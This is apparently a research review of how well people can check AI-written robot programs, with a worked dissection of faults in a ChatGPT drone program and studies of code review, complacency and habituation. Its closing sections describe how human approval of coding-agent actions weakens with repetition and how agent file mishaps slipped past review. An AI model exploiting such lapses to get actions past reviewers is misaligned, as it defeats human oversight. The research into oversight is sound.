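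Three other language models judged whether the actions were correct by comparing them with a reference solution. The commands returned made-up positions during the test, and any movement with properly formatted parameters counted as successful. A program that swung the arm through a shelf could have received full marks. The test therefore measures much the same things a reader can check in the text.

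Newer models do worse when a simulated robot has to find and handle the objects. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 household tasks in which the robot has to choose an object by its position or size, such as the second tool from the left. The model could revise its program over ten practice attempts at each task. The researchers then ran the final programs unchanged in new situations, for a total of 469 test runs.

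| Test | What counts as success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboEval, run by Hu and colleagues | Correct actions in a simulator without physical movement | GPT-4.5: 89% |
| Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues | Code that other models judge to be correct | Claude Opus 4.1: 85%; GPT-5: 81%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 46% |
| BEHAVIOR-Spatial, by Chen and colleagues | A simulated robot completes the task | Claude Fable 5.1: 51%; GPT-6: 47%; Gemini 3: 33% |

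The table shows that a high score for correct-looking code is weak evidence that the robot will succeed. It doesn't measure how much harder acting is than writing a plausible program, because the tasks differ.

In the BEHAVIOR-Spatial runs, the robot chose the wrong object or place 23% to 29% of the time with programs by these three models. The programs used separate vision software to find objects. A reader can see the mistake if the code miscounts from the left, but not if the code correctly requests the second tool from the left and the vision software returns the third. With programs by two small open models, the robot made fewer wrong choices (7% and 9%), but mainly because most of those runs ended before it had chosen anything.

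Programs fail much less often when they don't have to locate objects. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), models wrote programs for two simulated arms to take the lid off a gift box or fetch a block from inside it. The programs could use simulator information that a real robot wouldn't have, and they succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 starting positions. The tasks differed from the household ones, so better information may not explain the whole gap. Still, Fu and colleagues note that errors in perception and control could make otherwise correct programs fail in their own tests.

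Their results for programs written by human experts suggest that inspection has limits. One such program had a simulated robot find a radio and pick it up from a table. The robot got within a metre of the radio in 22 of 25 trials but picked it up in only nine. It often drove so close that the radio left its field of view or was blocked from sight. An AI system that could look at the result and move the robot to a better position succeeded in 14 trials. A reviewer checking the experts' program for missing steps or wrong signs wouldn't have learned where the camera would lose sight of the radio.

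The most recent figure comes from Auriga, a system that uses GPT-6 Astra and mixes programs with single commands. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded in 57.74% of 6,300 simulated attempts at robot tasks. Auriga displays each planned path before the robot moves and stops the robot if its movement strays too far from what the program declared. In a smaller comparison of 30 cases, removing the ability to write programs reduced successes from 30 to 19. Generated code can thus make a robot considerably more capable, though more than two in five attempts in the larger test failed.

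## What would a reviewer have to notice in one short drone program?

Most of the programs above have one or two faults, but a single program can have many more, and one fault can hide another. Vemprala and colleagues printed a program of about twenty lines for flying a simulated drone to a goal without hitting anything, and it has at least eight faults. In the printed conversation, the user points out two of them, and an error that could send the drone sideways into a wall remains at the end.

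### The request and the code

The drone has one distance sensor, which points forwards. The user asked for a program that flies the drone towards a set of coordinates in small steps. Before each step, the drone must have at least ten metres of clear space in front of it. If it doesn't, it should rotate until it does, step in the direction it is facing, and then face the goal again.

The function library includes `get_position`, `fly_to`, `get_yaw` and `set_yaw`. Yaw is the direction the drone's nose points. The definitions of both yaw commands include the words "in degrees". The request adds `get_distance`, which reads the sensor.

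ChatGPT's program starts by turning the drone towards the goal. With shorter variable names and no comments, the first part is:

```
pos = get_position('drone')
goal = [x_goal, y_goal, z_goal]
yaw = math.atan2(goal[1]-pos[0], goal[0]-pos[0]) * 180 / math.pi
set_yaw(yaw)
```

A position is a list of three numbers: x, y and height. Python counts from zero, so `[0]` means x and `[1]` means y. The function `atan2` takes the distance to the goal along y and the distance along x, and returns the angle from the x axis to the goal. The angle is in radians, where half a turn is π instead of 180. Multiplying by 180 and dividing by π converts it to degrees for `set_yaw`.

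Next come two loops, one inside the other:

```
while np.linalg.norm(np.array(pos) - np.array(goal)) > 0.5:
    distance = get_distance()
    while distance < 10:
        set_yaw(yaw+30)
        time.sleep(1)
        distance = get_distance()
```

The long expression in the first line is the straight-line distance between the drone and the goal. The outer loop repeats while this distance is more than half a metre. The inner loop repeats while something is less than ten metres ahead, and each time it sets a heading, waits a second and reads the sensor again.

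The last part, still inside the outer loop, moves the drone. With the step size written as a number, it is:

```
    step = [5 * math.cos(yaw), 5 * math.sin(yaw), 0]
    new_pos = [pos[i]+step[i] for i in range(3)]
    fly_to(new_pos)
```

The program uses cosine and sine to split a five-metre step into distances along x and y. It then adds these to the drone's position and sends the drone to the resulting position.

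### Why the drone never arrives

The line that calculates the first heading should subtract the drone's y from the goal's y, but it subtracts the drone's x. If the drone is at (10, 0) and the goal is at (20, 10), the correct heading is 45 degrees, but the program calculates 0 and points the drone along the x axis. The mistake is one wrong digit in a long line, and it has no effect when the drone's x and y are equal. According to the documentation for AirSim, the Microsoft simulator used in this example, a vehicle always starts at (0, 0, 0), so a test from there would give the right first heading.

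A more serious fault is that the program reads the drone's position only once, before the loops begin. After the drone has flown five metres, `pos` still contains the starting point, so the outer loop calculates the same distance to the goal and `fly_to` receives the same destination again. If the path is clear, the drone flies one step and hovers there while the program keeps running. Repeating the `get_position` line after `fly_to` would fix this.

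The drone could then make progress, but it would often miss the goal. Suppose the goal is 12 metres away. After two steps the drone is two metres short, and the third step takes it three metres too far. Even if it turns round, the next step takes it back to two metres short, and the cycle repeats forever. The outer loop ends only if a step finishes within half a metre of the goal, which happens for about one in five starting distances. A shorter last step would solve the problem.

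The third number in `step` is always zero, so the drone never climbs or descends. If the goal is more than half a metre above or below the drone, the drone will never reach it.

The request itself can keep the drone from reaching its goal. If a wall stands two metres behind the goal, the drone has less than ten metres of clear space once it is within eight metres of the goal, and it has to turn away. Even a program that followed the instructions perfectly would do this, so a reviewer would have to question the ten-metre rule rather than the code.

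### Turning away from an obstacle

The comment beside `set_yaw(yaw+30)` reads "rotate 30 degrees at a time", but the line does this only once, because `set_yaw` sets an absolute heading and the program never updates `yaw`. If `yaw` is 0, the first pass through the inner loop turns the drone to 30 degrees, and every later pass sets it to 30 degrees again. A drone facing a wide wall could stay there indefinitely, even if turning to 90 degrees would let it leave.

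If the drone does find clear space at 30 degrees, it flies in a different direction. Suppose it starts at (0, 0) facing along the x axis, with a tree eight metres ahead and the goal beyond it. The drone turns to 30 degrees, the sensor finds a clear path, and the inner loop ends. But the program calculates the step from `yaw`, which is still 0, so the drone flies five metres straight towards the tree.

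The drone stops three metres from the trunk only because the program never updates its position and keeps sending it to the same point. If a reviewer fixed only the position update, the next step could take the drone into the tree. The sensor would give no warning because at 30 degrees it points past the trunk.

Changing one line to `yaw = yaw + 30` and putting `set_yaw(yaw)` after it would let the drone keep turning. The fix would also pass the new heading to the step calculation, but that calculation has a separate fault.

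### Thirty degrees or thirty radians

Python's cosine and sine functions expect radians, and `yaw` is in degrees. Suppose the sensor has found a clear path at a heading of 30 degrees, and `yaw` is 30. The drone should move

(5 × cos 30°, 5 × sin 30°) = (4.33, 2.50).

Python instead calculates the cosine and sine of 30 radians. A radian is about 57.3 degrees, so 30 radians is about 1,719 degrees. Subtracting four full turns leaves 279 degrees, which is the same direction as −81 degrees. The resulting step is

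(5 × cos(30 rad), 5 × sin(30 rad)) = (0.77, −4.94).

The drone flies 111 degrees away from the direction the sensor checked. The definition of `fly_to` doesn't mention heading, so the drone may keep its nose at 30 degrees as it flies, with the sensor facing away from obstacles in its path.

The size of the error depends on the heading.

| Heading | Correct step (x, y) | Step in the program (x, y) | Angle between them |
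|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (5.00, 0.00) | (5.00, 0.00) | 0° |
| 30° | (4.33, 2.50) | (0.77, −4.94) | 111° |
| 45° | (3.54, 3.54) | (2.63, 4.25) | 13° |
| 60° | (2.50, 4.33) | (−4.76, −1.52) | 138° |
| 90° | (0.00, 5.00) | (−2.24, 4.47) | 27° |

Changing the heading by one degree turns the direction of flight by about 57 degrees. A test with the goal along the x axis would not reveal the error, and at 45 degrees an observer might blame the wind or a poor sensor. The fix is to convert the yaw to radians by writing `math.cos(math.radians(yaw))`, and to do the same for the sine.

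An attentive reader could catch the error from the program's first part, which converts an angle from radians to degrees, so `yaw` is in degrees when it reaches the cosine. Elsewhere in the paper, when a user asked for a flight at −30 degrees to inspect a turbine blade, the same model correctly wrote `math.radians(-30)` before using cosine and sine. A reviewer who had seen that program might reasonably, but wrongly, trust the model to handle angles.

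A reviewer can spot the conversion more easily when it is a named function than when it is a multiplication at the end of a long line. *Tutorial* (2026), a guide to driving small wheeled robots in formation, uses `math.degrees(math.atan2(uy, ux))` and states that both headings are in degrees. Developers could also put a rule about units in the prompt. *GSCE* (2025) describes a prompt for drone programs with separate parts for guidelines, commands, constraints and examples. This prompt had higher success rates than other prompting methods.

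Experienced programmers miss unit errors too. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which such errors made up more than 10% of the bugs in drones' built-in software, and reports that over 30% of them cause crashes. The paper's checking tool found 14 previously undetected bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two popular open-source autopilots. Many people can read that code, and they have much more time to do so than someone reviewing a program just before a flight.

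### The two corrections

The user first pointed out that the drone needs to face the goal again after each step, which the original request had included but the program had left out. ChatGPT agreed and wrote a placeholder, "Same code as before", followed by two lines that calculate the heading to the goal and turn the drone.

The new calculation uses the correct y coordinate, although nobody had mentioned the wrong index. Judging by the placeholder, the original line remains at the top of the program. The new lines still depend on `pos`, which nothing in the printed code updates, so they give the direction from the starting point rather than from the drone's current position. They also have to go inside the outer loop, because if they came after it, they would not run until the drone had arrived.

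The user then pointed out that the step calculation ignored the drone's current heading, and mentioned `get_yaw()`. This was a good catch, since it is the fault that sends the drone towards the tree. ChatGPT's new code, shortened in the same way, was:

```
heading = get_yaw()
step = [5 * math.cos(heading), 5 * math.sin(heading), 0]
```

The program now uses the right heading, but `get_yaw` returns degrees and the program treats the value as radians. In the tree example, the old code used a heading of 0, which is the same in both units. The new code uses 30 and sends the drone to (0.77, −4.94). The drone no longer flies at the tree, but it flies into space the sensor has never checked.

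ChatGPT's explanation of this change wouldn't have helped a reviewer. It repeats the explanation of the previous change, about facing the goal again, but the new lines do something else.

In their post about the project, Vemprala and colleagues wrote that the task took "some conversation with the human" and that ChatGPT's ability to make local improvements impressed them. The exchange shows that a user can describe a problem in words and get a change in the right place. But a model may fix only what the user mentions, so the result depends on what the user has noticed.

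The paper prints excerpts, which don't show how the program ended up. Microsoft's *PromptCraft-Robotics* (2023), the collection of examples that accompanies the paper, has a file for the full conversation and a link to a video. ChatGPT may have corrected the units or the position in a part that the paper omits. The printed revision contains the unit error, but this doesn't prove that the drone ever flew with it.

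Corrections can also introduce new mistakes. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) tested a model on edits to programs in RAPID, a language for industrial robot arms. With English prompts, the model was 99.63% accurate at changing a value, 91.97% at adding an offset to a movement and 83.72% at reversing a routine. When it failed to add an offset correctly, it mainly changed other values in the original instruction or added instructions that the routine didn't need. A reviewer should therefore compare the whole new program with the old one, which is difficult if part of the new program is a placeholder.

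### Who could find which fault

The table gives a judgement of what each kind of check could expose in the original program, not the results of a test. It assumes that the non-programmer reads the request, the code and its comments, that the programmer also has the library definitions, and that somebody watches the simulation.

| Fault | Non-programmer | Programmer | Simulation run |
|---|---|---|---|
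| The drone doesn't face the goal again | Likely, since no comment mentions this step | Likely | If an obstacle makes the drone turn |
| The first heading uses x instead of y | Unlikely | Likely with a careful reading | Not from (0, 0) |
| The drone turns by 30 degrees only once | Unlikely, because the comment is reassuring | Likely | If the path is still blocked after the first turn |
| The step ignores the turn | Unlikely | Likely | If an obstacle makes the drone turn |
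| The position never changes in the program | Unlikely | Likely | Yes, the drone stops after one step |
| The step treats degrees as radians | Very unlikely | Possible, if the reader checks units | At most headings, but not at 0 |
| The height never changes | Possible, if someone explains the three coordinates | Likely | Only if the goal is at another height |
| Steps of five metres miss the goal | Possible with some arithmetic | Possible | Only after someone fixes the position |

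The user in the paper noticed the missing turn towards the goal, which takes little programming knowledge to spot, and the unused heading, which takes more. A programmer has a fair chance of spotting most of the other faults, but may be tempted to stop looking after finding one.

A non-programmer watching a simulation could see the drone sliding sideways with its nose pointing in another direction. But the first run would probably end with the drone hovering five metres from its start, and the overshooting could appear only after somebody fixed that. The wrong index would show only if the drone started at a point where x and y differ, and a tester who hadn't read the faulty line of code would be unlikely to think of that.

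## Can people with little programming training find faults by reading code?

The judgements in that table are untested. No published experiment appears to have planted faults in generated robot programs and measured how many reviewers found, either by the reviewers' skill or by type of fault. Among the closest studies, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that one person who knew Python compared twelve generated robot programs to describe their differences, not to find faults. Kim and colleagues let users inspect the code but scored the finished programs, and the *SkillComposer* study collected ratings of usability and satisfaction.

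Evidence about reading code therefore has to come from studies of ordinary software, which apply to robots only indirectly. The most useful studies report a detection rate, the share of faulty programs (or of faults) that reviewers find. A few also count false alarms, in which a reviewer reports correct code as faulty.

### Students after one programming course

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory Python course and no other computing course. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. In each task, the student first read a description of a small function and wrote down what it should return for three inputs. They then read code written for the same problem by Meta's Code Llama and wrote down what that code would actually return. The code was faulty in half of the tasks.

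Students got all three answers right in 59.3% of the tasks when they worked from the description and in 32.5% when they worked from the code. They got about 81% of individual answers right with descriptions and about 45% with code. They did significantly worse on faulty code than on correct code.

One function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word and then sort the words. The main lines of a faulty version are:

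```
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
words.sort()
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
```

The first line reverses every word, the second sorts the list, and the third reverses them back. Given "cat" and "dog", a correct function returns "god" and "tac", but this one returns "dog" and "cat". To see the fault, a reader has to know that `[::-1]` reverses a word. One student had never seen two colons used that way.

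Zi and colleagues sorted the students' own accounts of what went wrong. A student could give several causes.

| Cause | Students (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Carelessness, such as a slip while working through the code | 19 |
| Python shorthand, such as `[::-1]` | 18 |
| A style of code the student wasn't used to | 14 |
| An unfamiliar function from Python's standard library | 13 |
| A gap in the basics, such as not knowing that lists count from zero | 7 |

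The researchers looked at the passages that students called unfamiliar and found that most of these students had been reading compact, conventional Python. Introductory courses usually teach longer ways of writing the same thing.

The students' accounts rarely mention the cause of error that may matter most for inspection. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description, although the code did something else. They seem to have worked out what the function was meant to do and assumed that the code did it, even though the researchers had reminded everyone that the code might contain bugs. Only three students said they had made this assumption. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some students may instead have been stuck on the code and repeated their earlier answer as their best guess.

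The 32.5% measures how often students predicted exactly what faulty code would return, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong with it. Half the students described code that they believed was faulty but whose output they couldn't predict, and ten of those 16 could point to the exact mismatch with the description. A reviewer who only had to approve or reject a program might therefore do better than 32.5%. But these students had completed a programming course, and most end users of a robot have not. Research on people who can't program at all has tended to give them descriptions to judge instead of code, as in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025).

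Beginners do much better when they learn that a fault exists from something other than reading the code. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students on an introductory course in the programming language C. Whenever a model's code passed all the tests for an exercise, the researchers' software tried to replace it with a version containing one small fault. A loop might run one step too far, or the code might swap a row number with a column number. Students could run the code, see a failed test, edit it and try again.

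When a student's first piece of generated code had a planted fault and the student chose to edit it by hand, 92.2% of the attempts ended in working code. The typical repair changed four characters. Robot programs contain similar mistakes (the drone program subtracted an x where it needed a y), so it is encouraging that beginners could fix them. But the students had been warned that the model was likely to make mistakes, and a failed test then confirmed that the code was faulty. The two studies used different exercises and languages, so we can't tell from their figures how much the tests helped. The studies do suggest that a beginner who can repair a fault may still approve a program that contains it if nothing draws their attention to the fault.

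### How scientists decide that code is good enough

Many people who will review robot programs have more experience than these students but are not professional programmers. Scientists are a reasonable stand-in for this group because they know their own field and write code to get a result, and many learned programming on the job.

O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 researchers at an American university. They had between one and fifty years of programming experience, and often worked in a language or library they knew only slightly. Eleven checked generated code by running it and looking at the output. Five described reading it line by line. Others looked for familiar patterns, such as the kind of loop they expected or function names they recognised. Four relied on the model's explanation, and one of them accepted a function because the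 model "gave a good paragraph about it".

O'Brien calls it circular to ask the same model to explain the code, since the explanation needs checking as much as the code does. The most popular method, running the code to see whether the output looks right, is usually harmless for a data analysis. But inspection of a robot program is supposed to happen before the program runs on the physical robot, so running it there cannot replace inspection.

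Most of the scientists were confident that they could catch errors, but their chat logs included several that they had missed. One asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The code, about forty lines long, smoothed the data over a window twice the correct length. It also contained a block with the comment "merge close bursts" that could never merge anything. The scientist noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

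Another scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The model added it but also removed the lines that turned the cameras on. The scientist found out the next day, after a night without recordings. Both scientists had named line-by-line reading as one of their checks, though the logs don't show whether they used it on these programs.

A wrong window length is much like a wrong speed or distance in a robot program, because the number looks plausible and a reviewer can tell it is wrong only by checking the original request. The camera case is harder because the missing lines leave no trace in the new program, so the reviewer has to compare it with the old one or know what should be there.

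O'Brien's fourteen interviews can't show how often scientists miss faults. O'Brien cites, as a rough guide, an experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which people with moderate programming experience read ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and overlooked the incorrect information in 39% of cases. Those answers mixed code with explanation, so the figure isn't a miss rate for code alone.

In a survey reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. More experienced respondents tended to report reading more carefully, but the correlation was modest (0.27). Of all respondents, 99.1% had at some point accepted code in which a subtle bug later appeared.

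*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) also reports that less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more than about four years of experience had more confidence in themselves. If the same is true of robot users, the people least able to find faults will also be the least inclined to look for them. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may well overstate how carefully they read code.

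### What trained programmers achieve

Professional programmers also miss many faults. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures, from a test of 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion written by a language model, and decided whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a function's result.

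The programmers recognised 49.0% of the incorrect assertions. They accepted 73.9% of the correct ones and wrongly rejected the other 26.1%. Guessing at random would have caught about as many incorrect assertions but rejected half of the correct ones, so the programmers did better than chance mainly because they rejected fewer correct assertions.

On one function, only 10% of those who saw the incorrect assertion recognised the mistake. The function lists the items that two lists have in common, each once. Given `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]`. The assertion looks sensible and holds for most lists, so a reader has to think of a list with a repeated item to see the fault.

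Participants' confidence averaged about four out of five whether they had judged correctly or not. Time was slightly more informative than confidence, since people who caught an incorrect assertion had spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one had spent 97. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience predicted accuracy, but everyone in the experiment could read Python, so this doesn't show that people without any training would have done equally well.

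A reviewer with these rates would screen robot programs poorly. Suppose ten programs in every hundred are faulty and a reviewer performs as these programmers did. The reviewer would reject about five of the ten faulty programs and 23 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 72 programs approved, five would be faulty. Inspection would lower the share of faulty programs among those that run from 10% to about 7%, and most of the rejected programs would be sound.

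The detection rate was similar in an earlier experiment with longer programs and more time. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience review programs of 75 to 528 lines, each with one to seven planted problems. Developers working without AI help took 42 minutes on average and found a median of 50% of the problems, although they could also run the program and its tests.

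Most of those problems were quality issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Only 22% of the planted problems in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones affected what the program did. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous faults a developer would find. Every program also had at least one planted problem, so there were no sound programs on which to measure false alarms.

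Telling reviewers that a language model wrote the code may make them look longer without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as a language model's work. Reviewers spent up to 60% more time looking at complex passages when these were labelled, but their eyes moved across the code in much the same way with or without the label. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to count how many the reviewers found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

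### Are robot programs easier to check?

People with little programming training should be able to find some faults. The apple program is two lines long, and a robot errand may need only ten or twenty. If developers choose clear names for the library's commands, a reader doesn't need to know much Python. Someone who asks a robot to take a cup to the kitchen can look for `pick("cup")`, `go_to("kitchen")` and `place("cup")`, in that order, and notice if one is missing.

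Readers seem to be best at this kind of comparison. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. On the easier ones, the programmers tended to match each part of the assertion with a part of the description. One quickly saw that an assertion was missing a requirement about whole numbers. When programmers judged by intuition instead, they were wrong in seven of twelve cases.

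End users' knowledge of the building and the task should also help them find faults. Readers in the studies of ordinary software had no chance to use such knowledge, so those studies may underestimate what an end user can find in a robot program.

Simple code loses its advantage once a program has to calculate something. The drone program calculates its next position with `[pos[i]+step[i] for i in range(3)]`, which has the same form as the lines that confused the students. Developers could tell the model to avoid shorthand and write such steps out in full. That would remove one of the causes of confusion the students described, but it would make the program longer.

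Missing information makes robot programs harder to check. The students in Zi and colleagues' study could have scored 100% using only what was on the screen. Someone checking a robot program, however skilled, may also need the library's documentation and knowledge of the room.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI reviewers checked functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function calculated interest rates between two known points with a straight line, although the convention called for a curve. All five AI reviews of that function objected to something else and declared the calculation correct. Across the functions, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the convention a reviewer could work out from the code. People reading robot code face the same difficulty with conventions for axes and units,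 though they might do better or worse than these models.

Readable names may also make faults harder to notice. If students tend to see what a function is supposed to do instead of what it does, a command called `move_to` or a comment such as "rotate 30 degrees at a time" could strengthen that tendency. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that adding AI-written comments influenced how much generated code 173 programmers used in their own solutions, whatever their expertise. The study did not measure whether they overlooked faults.

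People with little training would probably find more missing steps, wrong objects and impossible places in robot programs than the student results suggest, but very few faults in units, axes or calculations. Both predictions are inferred from evidence about other kinds of code.

### An experiment that would settle the question

O'Brien proposes measuring how many errors scientists detect in code and comparing this with how many they think they detect. A version for robot code would need programs with known faults, correct programs, and reviewers at several skill levels.

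The faults should be ones that models have made or that appear in published examples. Existing collections of failed programs contain enough of them.

| Planted fault | Example | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The robot reports what it saw without first returning to the person, a common failure in tests by Hu and colleagues | The request |
| Wrong size | A cylinder 15.5 centimetres tall becomes 6.5 in the code, as Chen and Huang found | The list of sizes or a ruler |
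| Wrong unit or direction | The code passes degrees to a function that expects radians, or reverses a sign | The library's documentation |
| Impossible place | The program sends the robot to a room that doesn't exist | A plan of the building |
| Fault that builds up in a loop | The robot reaches a third room with its gripper still full, as in the toy program from Hu and colleagues | The rule about carrying one object, and patience |

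For each request, the researchers would prepare a correct program and a copy with a planted fault. Each reviewer would see only one of the two, so nobody could find the fault by comparing them. Each type of fault would need several programs, because difficulty varies widely between programs. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, 10% of participants recognised an incorrect assertion for one function, and 82% did for another.

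An experiment on finding faults has to include sound programs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted defects and on 69 changes without defects. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of the 47 that reached it, also rejected 40 of the sound changes. In a robot experiment, some of the sound programs should look odd, such as one that uses a positive `x` to move backwards on a robot whose x axis points backwards. The researchers would have to run every program on the robot beforehand to confirm which ones were sound.

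Four groups of reviewers would cover the people considered in the early proposals: end users who have never programmed, people with one programming course, professional programmers who have never used a robot, and robotics engineers. Half of each group would see only the request and the program. The other half would also get the library's documentation and photographs of the room. If the extra material helped engineers but not end users, the end users' difficulty would be reading the code or the documentation rather than missing information.

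Each reviewer would judge ten programs, five of them faulty, with one fault of each type. Kaufman and colleagues chose ten items after people in a pilot test began to lose attention beyond that number. Half of the reviewers would have two minutes per program, close to the average time in that experiment, and half would have no limit. Testing longer sessions and repeated approvals would require a separate experiment.

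Reviewers would approve or reject each program, rate their confidence, and mark the line they thought was wrong. The marked line would show whether someone who rejected a faulty program had actually found the fault. In the astrophysics test, the AI reviewer cited the planted defect as the reason for 44 of its 46 correct rejections, but a nervous beginner might be right by luck much more often.

With 100 people in each group, each group would make 100 judgements on every type of fault. A measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a group that finds most faults of one type from a group that finds few. Comparing the time limits or the extra material within a group would take more people, since each half of the group would contain only 50.

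The most important comparison is between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If end users rejected 80% of the programs that send the robot to an impossible room but only 10% of the sound ones, it would make sense to ask them to check the robot's destination. If they rejected 25% of both the programs with a reversed axis and the sound ones, their approval would be no evidence that the robot will move in the right direction.

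## Do busy reviewers still catch faults?

Participants in code-reading experiments judge a few functions in one sitting and know that some may be wrong. An operator who approves robot programs between other jobs sees many more over weeks of work, and nearly all of them work correctly. Research on factory inspection, baggage screening and coding agents suggests that people in this position catch fewer faults than their reading ability would allow.

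### Checking a machine that is usually right

People tend to check a machine less well after it has been right many times, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, defines it as monitoring an automated system too little, so that failures get through. Both experts and novices do this, and it is more likely when the system is highly reliable.

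In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds, then missed five of the 24 in the last round. On average, students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects, and students working alone found 4.2.

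Both groups uncovered almost all of every board, took their time and felt they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked at the same areas with less attention. If so, a company can't confirm that a reviewer inspected a program by recording that they scrolled to the end and spent two minutes on it.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites a study in which people noticed fewer of a machine's errors when they had several tasks at once. An operator who approves programs while loading parts into a machine may therefore do worse than the students, who had nothing else to do.

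### Faults that hardly ever appear

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if no machine has checked the work first, which is known as the prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

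Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable loss in their ability to tell a target from a harmless object. A baggage screener who had seen no weapons all week, for example, would be more likely to let a doubtful shape pass. Radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

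The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. People who review robot code get similar feedback, because the programs they approve usually run without trouble, which suggests that approving them was correct. A rejected program doesn't run, so the reviewer may never find out whether it would have done any harm.

Searching a picture for a few seconds is different from reading code for several minutes, and nobody appears to have measured the prevalence effect for robot programs. But a code reviewer also has to decide whether to follow up a doubt. A parameter such as `y=0.1` might mean left or right, and a reviewer who hasn't found a reversed axis in months may not check the documentation. So an experiment in which half the programs are faulty will probably overestimate the share of faults the same people would catch at work.

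### Approving out of habit

People pay less attention to a request that appears fifty times a day than to one that appears once. This weakening of a response through repetition is called habituation. Recent figures on it come from the use of coding agents, many of which ask the user's permission before running a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

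Habituation may explain only part of the drop. The testers were also getting tired, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the same post. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. The experiment is better evidence because everyone in it should have rejected the command.

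Developers who say they review code carefully also approve some agent actions out of habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce.

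The survey gives little evidence that developers take more care when a machine could hurt somebody. The 65 who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other respondents, for six of the seven types of action. They were describing their own habits, and the actions were things like running commands or reading files, so the result may not hold for someone standing beside a robot arm.

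Robot programs may get closer attention if each approval covers a whole task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those users surely disagreed with the approach rather than found a fault, but the rejections suggest that people read plans. A household that makes thirty requests a day would reach its fiftieth approval on the second day, though the breaks between requests might help people stay alert.

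The wording of an approval request also affects whether reviewers catch faults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For instance, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Similarly, a robot prompt that reads "Run `tidy_table`?" doesn't show the user what the code will do.

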